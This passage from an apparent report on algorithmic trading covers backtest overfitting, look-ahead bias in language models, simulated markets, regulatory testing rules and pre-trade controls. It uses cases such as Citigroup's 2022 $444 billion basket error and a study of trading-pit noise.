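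David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado built a correction on this formula in 2014 and called it the deflated Sharpe ratio. It compares the best strategy's ratio with SR₀ instead of zero:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)]

T is the number of returns in the backtest, and s and k are their skewness and kurtosis. These two terms lower the result for a strategy that usually makes small gains but occasionally suffers a large loss. SR and SR₀ have to be calculated at the same frequency as the returns, for example daily.

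For normally distributed daily returns, the second square root is almost exactly 1. Suppose the best of 45 strategies shows an annual ratio of 1.5 over five years. That exceeds the expected best of 1 by 0.5, or 1.12 standard deviations, which gives a deflated ratio of about 87%, so a strategy with a true ratio of only 1 would reach 1.5 about 13% of the time. Many researchers want a deflated ratio of at least 95%, which would require a measured ratio of about 1.74. If the developer had tried 1,000 strategies, a measured ratio of 1.5 would give a deflated ratio of only 54%.

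The correction depends on an accurate count of attempts. A developer who tried 1,000 strategies but remembers 45 will report 87% instead of 54%. Counting 1,000 versions of one rule with slightly different settings as separate strategies makes the correction too severe, because they behave like far fewer independent strategies. The deflated ratio also doesn't detect mistakes that raise every result, such as underestimating trading costs. The most useful precaution is for the firm's software to log every backtest automatically, including the abandoned ones.

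Firms can also hide the most recent year of data from the developers until the end. This check works properly only once, because developers who adjust a strategy after it fails and then test it again have started to fit it to the hidden year as well.

### Language models that have read the test period

A backtest assumes that the program has no information about later events. A language model trained on text up to 2024 can break this assumption when a firm tests it on news from 2021, because its training text may include reports of how the shares moved afterwards. Researchers call the resulting error look-ahead bias. Removing dates from the news or telling the model to ignore later events does not remove what the model learned in training.

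The cleanest way to measure the bias from exposure to the test period is to train two versions of a model, one with text from that period and one without. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports that exposure raised the Sharpe ratio of trading signals from 3.20 to 3.65 for DatedGPT-instruct, from 3.37 to 3.52 for PIT-4B, and from 0.86 to 1.46 for a fine-tuned version of PIT-4B. The ChronoGPT models performed weakly and showed no such pattern. The inflation therefore ranged from nothing to about 70%.

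Few firms can train a language model twice. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) proposes a correction for existing models. The method finds a prompt that makes a model use memorized past outcomes, then reduces their influence on the model's answers. The reduction is stronger for companies and dates that the model seems to have memorized well. In tests with five models and five very large companies, the largest average correction to a model's return within its training period was −67.1%.

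A method like this could remove real skill along with memory, so Li and colleagues checked it on 2025 data from after the training period, where there should be no memory to remove. For the three larger models, the average Sharpe ratio stayed within 0.10 of its uncorrected value, which suggests that the method left most of their skill intact. The bias is probably smaller for obscure companies, which get less press coverage than very large ones.

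Li and colleagues also ranked eleven models by their backtest results and compared this with their ranking on later data. The rank correlation was 0.779 before the correction and 0.846 after it. A contaminated backtest may still help a firm choose between models, although it exaggerates what the chosen model will earn. Measurements of this exaggeration vary too much for a firm to correct for it by deducting a standard percentage.

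Less demanding checks can at least warn that a model may be recalling past returns rather than forecasting them. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026), which uses language models to forecast currencies, compares GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 over a period covered only by GPT-4o's training data. It also prompts the model to recall past currency returns and builds a portfolio from the answers. If the forecasting strategy earns no more than this memory portfolio, there is little reason to think the forecasts rely on reasoning. If it earns more, the result is less conclusive, because memory may affect the model's forecasts even when the model cannot state the remembered figures on request.

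The safest way to avoid look-ahead bias is to test a model only on news published after it was trained. Kirtac restricts the main results to news published after both the developer's disclosed training cut-off and the model's release. Of the six sentiment methods compared, Meta's LLaMA-3 earned the highest Sharpe ratio after costs. But Meta released LLaMA-3 in April 2024 and Kirtac's data end in January 2026, so the test period lasts 21 months at most. Over such a short period, the best of 45 strategies with no skill would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.7. A firm that tests this way is therefore more likely to mistake luck for skill, and the test period starts again whenever it switches to a newer model.

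### Simulated markets

The simplest way to simulate a market is to replay recorded orders from a real exchange and insert the program's orders among them. Suppose the record shows 2,000 shares for sale at £5.00, 2,000 at £5.01 and 3,000 at £5.02. If the program buys 5,000 shares, the simulator can calculate that the program would pay an average of £5.008 per share.

A replay of recorded market data cannot show how other traders would react to the program being tested. If the program bought 5,000 shares in a real market, sellers who saw the purchase might raise their prices, and other programs might start buying too. In the replay, the recorded traders act as they did on the original day, when nobody made that purchase. The price returns to its historical path within moments, so the program appears to trade at almost no lasting cost. Orders that wait in the market for a buyer or seller raise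 a similar difficulty, because the tester has to guess whether they would have traded and how the people who traded on the original day would have reacted to losing their place.

Replayed market prices don't respond to an algorithm's orders, which limits tests of legal compliance as well as profit. A firm must ensure that its algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading. Replaying a crash can show whether the algorithm stops buying or breaches a limit, but not whether it would have made the crash worse.

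An agent-based simulator replaces recorded market data with artificial traders that follow rules and react to current prices. Some trade on an estimate of a share's value, some follow trends, and others quote prices to buy and sell. The tester can run the market twice with the same random events, once with the new program and once without it, and the difference between the two price paths is the program's effect. The tester can also run several copies of the program together to see whether one copy's trades trigger trades by the others.

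In 2019, Tucker Balch and colleagues compared market replays with simulated markets. They noted that a replay hardly responds to the program being tested, while the realism of a simulated market is hard to judge. Artificial traders following very different rules can produce prices with the same statistical features as real ones, such as occasional large jumps, so matching those features does not show that the artificial traders would respond to a large order as real traders do. Dangerous behavior under many different sets of rules is good evidence that the program has a fault, but simulated profits are poor evidence of how much it will earn.

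The FCA found that some of the ten firms simulated theoretical stress scenarios, some used past periods of market stress, and others did both. The better firms added new episodes of stress to their test data soon after they happened. At some firms, the tests were unsophisticated or did not seem to cover a wide range of conditions. Some also focused on testing whether the algorithm worked and relied mostly on surveillance after trading to detect misconduct, such as manipulative patterns of orders. A simulator records every order the algorithm places, so a firm could run its surveillance software on the test results before release at little extra cost.

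Firms that bought algorithms from vendors relied on the vendors' simulation tests. The law allows firms to use a vendor's test environment but leaves them fully responsible for the testing. A vendor tends to test the algorithm with typical settings, while the buyer may use it with other limits or in less active shares.

### Conformance and stress tests

A conformance test checks that a trading program interacts with the venue's matching logic as intended and processes the venue's data correctly. RTS 6 requires this test when a firm first joins a trading venue, when the venue materially changes its systems, and before the firm releases or materially updates an algorithm. For example, the firm might send an order for 1,000 shares, have the test system fill 400 of them, and check that the program then counts 600 as outstanding. If the program missed the partial fill and sent another order for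 1,000, the firm could end up with 1,400 shares.

Most firms in the FCA's review ran the required conformance tests, and some ran many more. Others had poorly defined procedures, which sometimes led to poor records. Even a thorough conformance test has a narrow purpose. Knight's eighth server would probably have passed one, since exchanges accepted and filled its unwanted orders.

A stress test checks whether a firm's systems can handle heavy traffic. At least once a year, the firm must test them with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test covers the monitoring and emergency controls as well as the trading program, so it can reveal weaknesses like that of Knight's PMON, a monitoring tool that fell behind when trading was busy.

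The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading in February 2026. ESMA (2026) recognises that doubling trades in a test is harder than doubling messages, because each test trade has to go through the whole cycle from order to post-trade processing. It therefore expects a "reasonable level of assurance" that systems could process twice the peak number of trades.

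Testing at twice the six-month peak may still be too little. If the busiest day in the past six months had 4 million messages, the firm has to test for only 8 million, even if a day during a crisis two years earlier had 12 million. The regulation also does not state whether the peak is per day, minute or second. A system that can process 8 million messages over a day may fail if 100,000 of them arrive in one second. A prudent firm would therefore test for the largest burst in its history plus the load its own program could generate if it malfunctioned.

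### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the program receives live data and makes decisions, but the firm records the orders without sending them. This reveals faults that tests on recorded data tend to miss, such as missing prices and news stories that arrive late or in an unfamiliar format. The International Organization of Securities Commissions warns that AI systems may perform badly if live data differ from the data used to train them, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services*. A shadow run lets the firm detect such differences before they cost money.

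After a shadow run, a particularly useful check is to backtest the same days and compare the two sets of decisions. They should match exactly, apart from any deliberate randomness. Suppose the backtest buys a share at 9:00:00, when a news item was published, but the live program buys at 9:00:03, when the item reached the firm. The backtest used the news three seconds too early, and for a strategy that trades on news, this could account for most of the profit.

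Shadow running is much less informative about profit. Over one month, the measured annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill has a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a good month provides almost no evidence of skill. But the system makes thousands of forecasts in a month, and the firm can compare their accuracy with the accuracy of forecasts in the backtest.

In a staged release, the algorithm then sends real orders to the market. RTS 6 requires a firm to set limits before release on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it uses. The regulation does not specify how low these limits should be or what evidence would justify raising them, so a firm can comply with limits so high that they hardly restrain the algorithm.

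The FCA found that firms released algorithms slowly and in phases. Some began with small pilot trades, which staff examined closely. Many firms repeated the full review of an established algorithm before using it in a new market. This is sensible because a program that has worked for years in heavily traded shares may move prices sharply in a market with fewer buyers and sellers.

Small trades are a poor guide to the effects of large ones. According to a common rule of thumb, an order's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size. If a pilot order for 100 shares moves the price by 0.01%, an order for 10,000 shares would move it by about 0.1%. A strategy that expects to gain 0.06% per trade would then make money in the pilot and lose money at full size. Raising the limits in several steps lets the firm see costs rising before the strategy starts losing money. A program may still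 reach full size without ever having traded through a market crash, because one may not happen while the limits are being raised.

### When a change calls for new tests

The law requires a firm to test its program again after a material change. ESMA defines this broadly as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include new decision rules, new order types, different risk limits, a replacement data feed, use in a new market, and retraining or modifying a machine-learning component.

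ESMA says it would be good practice to consider retesting after the changes it gives as examples. This is weaker than the definition, under which a firm would retest after each retraining, since retraining can almost always alter a model's behaviour. A firm that relies on the good-practice wording could decide that a routine update does not need retesting. Following the definition is safer and need not be expensive. The firm could run the old and new models on the same 10,000 past stories and examine the cases in which the program would now trade differently.

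ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a program adjusts itself every week, and each adjustment makes its typical order 1% larger. If the firm retests only when a new version differs from the previous one by more than 5%, it will not retest at any point in the year, although the typical order will have grown by 68%. If the firm instead compared each version with the last one it had tested, it would have to retest in the fifth week. The comparison has to cover several measures, including how often the program trades and how long it holds its positions, because these can change while order size stays the same.

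Most firms in the FCA's review had a clear and consistent definition of a material change, although some had not documented one properly. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. Others looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as immaterial. The second practice seems more valuable because it lets the firm measure how often it misclassifies changes. A manager who has to approve hundreds of minor changes may stop reading them.

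ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, specifically addresses AI, and that the EU's AI Act does not currently list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. It recommends that firms cover AI in the annual self-assessment they already have to perform. An existing rule requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA infers from this rule that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

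A general understanding of a model does not require knowing every calculation inside it, so the need for one conflicts less than it seems to with FMSB's preference for checking a model's outputs. For the news program, compliance staff could learn which stories the model reads, what range of scores it can produce and how the code turns a score into an order. They could then judge what would happen if every score were wrong, which is more useful for setting limits than knowing why one story scored 0.8 instead of 0.7.

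### Proving that code obeys a rule

All six tests examine a sample of cases. If each of ten orders can have any of 1,000 prices and 1,000 quantities, there are 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, and no firm could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Formal verification covers all of them by proving mathematically that the code obeys a stated rule. Engineers describe the program and the rule in a precise logical language, and software called a theorem prover checks every step of the proof. Some provers can also search for a counterexample, an input that breaks the rule.

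Researchers have applied this method to the matching logic of exchanges, which suits it because the rules are short and exact. Mohit Garg and Suneel Sarswat (2022) formalised three rules for continuous trading. Matching must not leave a buyer and a seller in the market who could still trade with each other. It must give priority to orders with better prices and, at the same price, to earlier orders. It must also neither create nor lose shares.

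Garg and Sarswat proved that any two matching programs that obey all three rules produce the same trades from the same orders. They also proved that a particular matching algorithm obeys the rules, and turned it into a program that checks an exchange's trading records for violations. A trading firm could use such a program in its simulated market to rule out order matching as a source of error.

These proofs concern a mathematical model of an exchange in which each order has a distinct identifier and arrival time. They also depend on the theorem prover and the software that turns the verified algorithm into a working program. They do not show that any real exchange's software is correct. The checker can find violations in that software's output, but only if the exchange's records of orders and arrival times are accurate.

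Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich, whose company sells verification software, reported in 2017 that the published order-priority rules of a private trading venue run by the bank UBS were faulty. They modelled the rules, and their software found that order A could rank ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, so the rules did not always determine which order should trade first. Ordinary testing could easily miss this contradiction because it appears only with particular combinations of three orders. The researchers worked from the public description, not the venue's code, so their result shows a flaw in the rules as UBS described them but does not establish how the live system behaved.

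In a program that uses machine learning, proofs are most practical for the code around the model. Nobody can prove that a language model will score news correctly, because there is no exact definition of a correct score. But engineers can prove that the surrounding code never buys more than 20,000 shares, whatever score the model produces. The proof remains valid when the firm retrains the model, but the firm has to check it again whenever the surrounding code changes. The proof assumes that the code receives an accurate count of the shares already bought. If reports of completed trades arrive late, the program could exceed 20,000 shares even though the proof contains no mistake.

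## Checking each order before it reaches the market

Tests before release cannot cover every input a program will receive, and they do not catch mistakes such as a trader typing a number into the wrong box. Firms therefore also apply automatic pre-trade controls to every order.

### What each control catches

The table uses the earlier example of an algorithm that should buy 150 shares at no more than £5.02, as part of a purchase of 20,000 shares for a pension fund. The limits are illustrative.

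| Control | What it does | Error it catches | Error that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Rejects prices more than 5% from the latest market price | A price of £50.20 instead of £5.02 | 15,000 shares at £5.02 |
| Maximum order value and volume | Rejects orders above £25,000 or 5,000 shares | 15,000 shares instead of 150 | A hundred unwanted orders for 150 shares |
| Message limit | Stops a program that sends more than 50 messages a second | A fast loop that places and cancels orders | One huge order, or a slow loop |
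| Position or capital threshold | Rejects orders that would take total holdings or money at risk past a limit | Purchases that continue long after the fund has its 20,000 shares | A small purchase of the wrong company's shares |
| Repeated-order check | Rejects an order that matches a recent one | The same order sent twice after a connection fails | A repeat for 151 shares instead of 150 |
| Kill switch | Cancels all unfilled orders at once | Any error that someone has noticed | Everything that has already traded |

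A firm needs limits on both the value and the volume of an order because share prices differ so much. An order for 5,000 shares is worth £25,000 at £5 a share but £2.5 million at £500. The position threshold should include unfilled orders. If a firm with a £5 million threshold holds £4 million of shares and has £800,000 of unfilled orders, a new order for £500,000 could take it past the threshold, even though there is room for it when only current holdings are counted.

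EU rules also require a version of the repeated-order check that counts how often a strategy has repeated. This version would stop a loop even if the order quantity changed slightly each time.

A control can cause an error if it blocks only part of a trade. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, gives an example in its *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London broker. In May 2018 the broker planned to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction with no price limit. The price rose, then fell back the next morning, and the broker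 lost $2.7 million.

Controls can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's technicians switched off a check in the order router because another system already performed it. A software bug also switched off the router's checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. In May the router generated more than a million orders for one company's shares, at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitoring staff depended on notifications from the disabled check, so it was the exchange that discovered the problem. A test with a deliberate duplicate order after the January change would probably have exposed the bug.

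### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block stops an order outright, while a soft block warns the trader, who can override it. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), EU firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks at lower thresholds.

ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trader or trading desk can override it. Traders should also not be able to evade the block by splitting the order. Any change to the limit should involve the risk management and compliance departments. RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but only for a specific trade, after risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

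ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as entering the order's details again. This should catch many slips, because someone who typed 15,000 instead of 150 is unlikely to do so twice. It works less well if the trader has misunderstood what a box on the screen means.

A hard block offers little protection if traders can change the limit it enforces. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients, without the approval that the firm's policy required. They did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but nothing had prevented the traders from raising it further.

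### The US market access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains that it covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that give their customers access. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls reasonably designed to reject:

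- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a pre-set credit or capital threshold
- orders outside appropriate limits on price or size
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders in securities that the customer or broker may not trade.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a customer cannot raise its own limit. Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying.

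The rule sets no numerical thresholds. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff leave the thresholds to the broker's reasonable business judgement, but expect the broker to show why it chose each threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. They also require automated controls whenever an electronic system helps to execute a trade, even if two people negotiated it on an exchange floor.

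This flexibility is sensible because no single limit would suit both a pension fund and a firm that trades thousands of times a minute. But like RTS 6, the rule leaves room for limits too high to stop much. FINRA, which oversees US brokers day to day, still finds firms that set unreasonable thresholds or don't explain the ones they chose, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

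Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the SEC proposed amending the market access rule because it plans to repeal a separate rule, Rule 611. The market access rule mentions Rule 611 only in an exemption for brokers that route orders for exchanges, so the amendments should leave the rule's limits unchanged.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

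On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that the trader typed 58 million into the box for quantity instead of value. The order system created a basket to sell 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600. The total was $444 billion, spread over 349 orders.

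The trader checked the size in only one field. That field multiplies the quantity by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable and the system used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the rest were soft. The basket had also exceeded a $100 million soft limit on its total value. But that warning was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing market data it showed only that the system could not find the total. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the whole list. A second pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

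| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused more, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution algorithm received the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
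| The broker sold shares before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks applied to single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that passed them averaged about $670 million, more than eleven times the value of the whole basket the trader meant to sell. The London desk had no hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and in 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that a block of this kind would have stopped the entire basket.

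The execution algorithm limited the damage because it spread the sales over the day. The trader noticed a large unexpected position at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10. By then the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about the size of the orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

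Citigroup lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. ESMA calls the event a flash crash in the Nordic markets, and the trade publication Fundstech attributes it to the Citigroup trader's error. The FCA and PRA say only that the sales coincided with the fall, but the timing makes a causal link very likely.

The FCA fined the broker £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine covered weaknesses going back to 2018. It was the regulator's first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). In August 2020, Citigroup's own auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders were overriding soft blocks appropriately. After a smaller incident that November, a trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems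 with market data and price limits. By 2022, traders had good reason to expect a warning to be harmless.

### What ESMA found, and what it advised

The flash crash led ESMA and national regulators to examine pre-trade controls across the EU. They sent questionnaires to a sample of firms (ESMA, 2024). In July 2025 ESMA reported that most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

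This summary includes no counts, but the Finnish regulator published more detail about its part of the exercise. The Financial Supervisory Authority's *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025) found that firms had generally put the required controls in place. At some firms the compliance department appeared to have no role in the controls, and at one even the risk managers took no part. The traders and their managers therefore set the limits on their own trading and dealt with the alerts. These findings rest on the firms' own answers, which are more likely to understate such problems than exaggerate them.

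ESMA responded to the exercise in its 2026 briefing. It expects trading, risk management and compliance staff to set the limits together, support them with quantitative data and write down the reasons. The limits should reflect how volatile and heavily traded each instrument is. Firms should allow for the full range of signals that an AI model might send to the trading program, and should test the controls before use, after major changes and after incidents.

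ESMA says that when an algorithm splits up a large order, the firm should check the original order, each smaller order and the running total of the smaller orders. If the firm checks only the smaller orders, an order mistakenly entered as 2 million shares instead of 20,000 could reach the market in pieces of 150 shares, each of which would pass the check.

Firms should also record how often each control triggers, but a limit that has never triggered may be either well chosen or far too high. To find out which, a firm can multiply the quantities in a year of past orders by 10, 100 and 1,000, and count how many of these deliberate errors the limit would stop.

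### How many warnings a person can use

Suppose a desk sends 200,000 orders a day and a soft block flags 0.5% of them, producing 1,000 warnings a day. If one order in a million is wrong, the desk makes one error every five days and receives 5,000 warnings in that time. At most one warning in 5,000 therefore concerns a real error, and the proportion is lower if the block misses some errors.

A flagged order may still be 200 times as likely to be wrong as an average order, so the warnings are informative. But a person who spent 20 seconds on each warning would need more than five and a half hours a day and would find about one error a week, so most people would start clicking through the warnings without checking the orders.

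Changing the limit affects how many errors it flags and how much attention each warning gets. The table shows four settings over a year of 250 trading days, in which the desk makes 50 errors. The figures in the third and fourth columns are assumptions.

| Orders flagged | Warnings a day | Errors flagged in a year | Flagged errors the trader recognises | Errors stopped in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
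| 2% | 4,000 | 49 | 5% | About 2 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 45 | 20% | 9 |
| 0.05% | 100 | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 0.005% | 10 | 16 | 90% | About 14 |

Under these assumptions, tightening the limit from 0.5% to 2% flags four more errors a year but stops seven fewer, because the trader no longer reads the warnings. Loosening it to 0.05% flags 15 fewer errors but stops 12 more. Loosening it further does harm because the limit then misses too many errors. The best setting depends on how quickly traders' attention declines as warnings increase. A firm can measure this by planting false orders in a training copy of the system and counting how many its traders catch.

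Setting limits to suit each share can reduce false warnings without missing more errors. A general limit of $50 million would allow a $40 million order in a small company, even if that equalled ten days' trading, but would trigger a warning for a routine $60 million order in a very large company. Citigroup's soft limit of 30% of a share's average daily volume was better designed because it adjusted to each share. Its weakness was that the system displayed one mistake as 711 messages. A single message giving the basket's value and the desk's usual basket size would have been much harder to dismiss.

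Limits also need review after unusual periods. Citigroup had a control that suspended orders in a share once its price had moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup raised this limit to 15%, and it did not review the limit until after the 2022 incident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the orders in the basket. The FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

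### When to use a hard block

A hard block is preferable when the expected loss from letting a flagged order through exceeds the cost of stopping a correct one. If p is the probability that the order is wrong, L is the loss from an error and C is the cost of blocking a correct order, the condition is:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an error costs £5 million on average, and blocking a correct order costs £2,000 because the price moves while risk managers review it. At the soft limit, where one flagged order in 5,000 is wrong, the expected loss from errors is £1,000 per flagged order. This is less than the cost of a block, so a warning is better. Now suppose that correct orders exceed a much higher limit 12 times a year and wrong ones exceed it once. One in 13 orders above this limit is then wrong, and the expected loss is about £385,000 per order. The firm should block all 13, even though this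 delays 12 correct orders a year.

The calculation assumes that warnings have no effect, so it favours a hard block slightly too often where traders read warnings carefully. The assumption is accurate for orders that a program generates and sends within milliseconds, because nobody has time to read a warning. A soft block can help with these orders only if it holds them until someone responds, and that delay would make many automated strategies useless.

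### A limit on the size of an error

Suppose a firm limits a program to £10,000 per order, ten orders a second and a total position of £2 million. If a fault made the program buy shares as fast as these limits allow, it would reach the position limit in 20 seconds. If the shares then fell by 5% before the firm could sell them, the firm would lose £100,000. The firm can calculate this loss without knowing what the fault might be, and the calculation is the same whether a person, a fixed rule or a machine-learning model chose the orders.

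A program can still lose money quickly without exceeding the position limit. One that alternately buys and sells £10,000 of shares never holds more than £10,000, but at ten orders a second it trades £100,000 a second. If each trade costs 0.05% of its value, the program loses £50 a second, or £180,000 an hour. To stop it, the firm needs a separate limit on losses or on the total amount traded.

Errors below the limits also pass. After the 2022 incident, Citigroup set a $4 billion hard block on baskets for its London desk and reduced the limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. If a trader now typed one extra zero and sold $580 million of shares instead of $58 million, the basket would probably pass both limits, and only the soft block at $100 million would give a warning.

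A much smaller mistake might not even trigger a warning. If the pension fund's algorithm sold 150 shares instead of buying them, the order would have an acceptable price and size, and it would reduce the fund's position. The broker could catch this by comparing the order with the client's instruction to buy. A firm that trades on its own forecasts has no such instruction, so its controls treat orders based on good and bad forecasts the same way.

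## What traders could hear, and what replaced it

Pre-trade controls compare an order with preset limits. They don't warn a trader that the market is about to get harder to trade in. In markets run by people, traders got some of this warning from the noise around them. Most of that noise is now gone. Whether its loss removed a safeguard depends on what traders could learn from it and how reliable it was.

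### Why the pits were loud

In open outcry, traders stood on the steps of a pit and traded by voice and hand signal. Brokers carried out customers' orders, while traders known as locals mostly traded their own money. A broker who wanted 50 contracts called out or signalled a price and a quantity, and anyone in the pit could accept. Both sides then wrote the trade on a card. Exchange staff watched from a tower at the edge of the pit and entered each new price for display in the room and around the world.

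Traders could trade using hand signals alone, but Coval and Shumway (2001), in *Is Sound Just Noise?*, suggest that they shouted to improve their chances of trading first. On an electronic exchange, the earlier of two orders at the same price trades first. In a busy pit, traders could not always remember who had made an offer first, and they often dealt with the first person they noticed. Yelling, waving and jumping helped a trader get noticed but were tiring, so traders did this mainly when they badly wanted to trade at once.

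A trader might be in a hurry because prices seemed about to swing, because few people would soon be willing to take the other side, or because he had a large position to get rid of. A rise in noise without a matching rise in trading could therefore be an early sign of trouble. This sign was hard to fake for long because making the noise took effort.

Open outcry at the Chicago Board of Trade dated from 1848, but in the 1990s electronic exchanges quickly took business from open-outcry markets. Germany's electronic futures exchange began trading futures on ten-year German government bonds in 1990, competing with a London trading pit. By April 1998, the exchange had 81% of that market.

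The Chicago pits lasted longer. In February 2015 CME Group, which owned the Board of Trade, announced that it would close most of its futures pits in Chicago and New York. By then they handled only 1% of its futures volume (Traveller, 2015, *CME Group Closes Open Outcry Futures Trading in Chicago and New York*). Several floor traders fought the decision (Reed, 2015, *Most trading pits to close at Chicago Board of Trade*). The closure moved from 2 July to 6 July 2015. The pit for S&P 500 futures stayed open, and traders still dealt in some options by voice.

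### A microphone over the bond pit

In 1998 Coval and Shumway set up a directional microphone on top of a 20-foot tower and pointed it into the Board of Trade's pit for 30-year Treasury bond futures, which are contracts to buy or sell US government bonds at a later date. More than 400 people worked in the pit, which had the second-largest trading volume of any futures market in the world.

The recordings cover 46 days between 20 May and 2 September, with a gap of about six weeks because the researchers forgot to switch off their laptop's automatic sleep setting. The laptop's clock also drifted by a few seconds a day, which the researchers corrected by finding the exchange's opening and closing bells in the recordings.

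The pit was always louder at the open and the close, so Coval and Shumway subtracted the average level for each time of day. Their measure adds up the logarithm of the sound level at 128 frequencies. Its standard deviation is 37.92, which corresponds to roughly doubling the level at every frequency.

They then tested whether a change in sound predicted how much the price moved in later minutes. A loud pit might merely reflect trading that everyone could already see, so they controlled for recent price changes, trading volume, the price of a stock index future and the time of day. Across 17,590 minutes of data, an increase in sound still predicted larger price moves one and two minutes later.

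In the main result, a rise in sound of one standard deviation increased the chance of a price move of at least two ticks within a minute from 3.70% to 4.33%. A tick was the usual smallest price change, worth $31.25 on a contract for $100,000 of bonds. The model works with odds, and each extra unit of sound multiplies them by e^0.0043. One standard deviation is 37.92 units, which multiplies the odds by 1.177, from 0.0384 (a probability of 3.70%) to 0.0452 (4.33%).

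This slightly overstates the effect of a typical change. The figure of 37.92 is the standard deviation of the sound level, but the model uses minute-to-minute changes in that level, whose standard deviation is 27.56. With 27.56, the probability is about 4.15%.

Market depth also fell after the noise rose. Leaving out two negligible terms, Coval and Shumway's simplest model of depth is:

ΔP = (0.00911 + 0.000085 × L) × C

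ΔP is the price change over one minute, C is customers' net purchases in thousands of contracts, and L is the previous minute's sound level relative to normal. At a normal sound level, net purchases of 389 contracts raised the price by about 0.11 ticks. When the sound level was one standard deviation above normal, the same purchases raised it by about 0.15 ticks, or 35% more.

Including sound only slightly raised the share of the variation in price changes that the model explained, from 4.11% to 4.61%. Price changes over a single minute are mostly unpredictable, so even half a percentage point is of some interest to economists, but a trader who relied on it would still have been surprised by nearly every move.

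Other effects were weaker still. After the noise rose, customers' share of trading increased by about half a percentage point, from an average of 28%. Locals also accepted slightly worse prices to reduce large positions. A local with 1,000 contracts to sell gave up about $2 per contract at normal noise and $4 when the pit was loud.

The results hardly changed when Coval and Shumway removed the minutes around 148 scheduled news announcements, and they held in both halves of the sample. But all the evidence comes from one pit in one summer, and the researchers do not report using a model fitted to one period to forecast another.

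They also describe an accidental test of whether traders needed to hear the pit. The bond pit and the pit for ten-year notes had been next to each other, but when the exchange moved to a new building in 1997, they were 25 feet apart. Traders in the ten-year pit complained that they had lost their feel for the bond market. The exchange gave them monitors with live video from inside the bond pit, but nobody used them.

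Coval and Shumway infer that the traders had been relying on sound. This is plausible, but the traders would have had good reason to ignore the video even if sound had no value, because watching a monitor meant looking away from the people in the pit.

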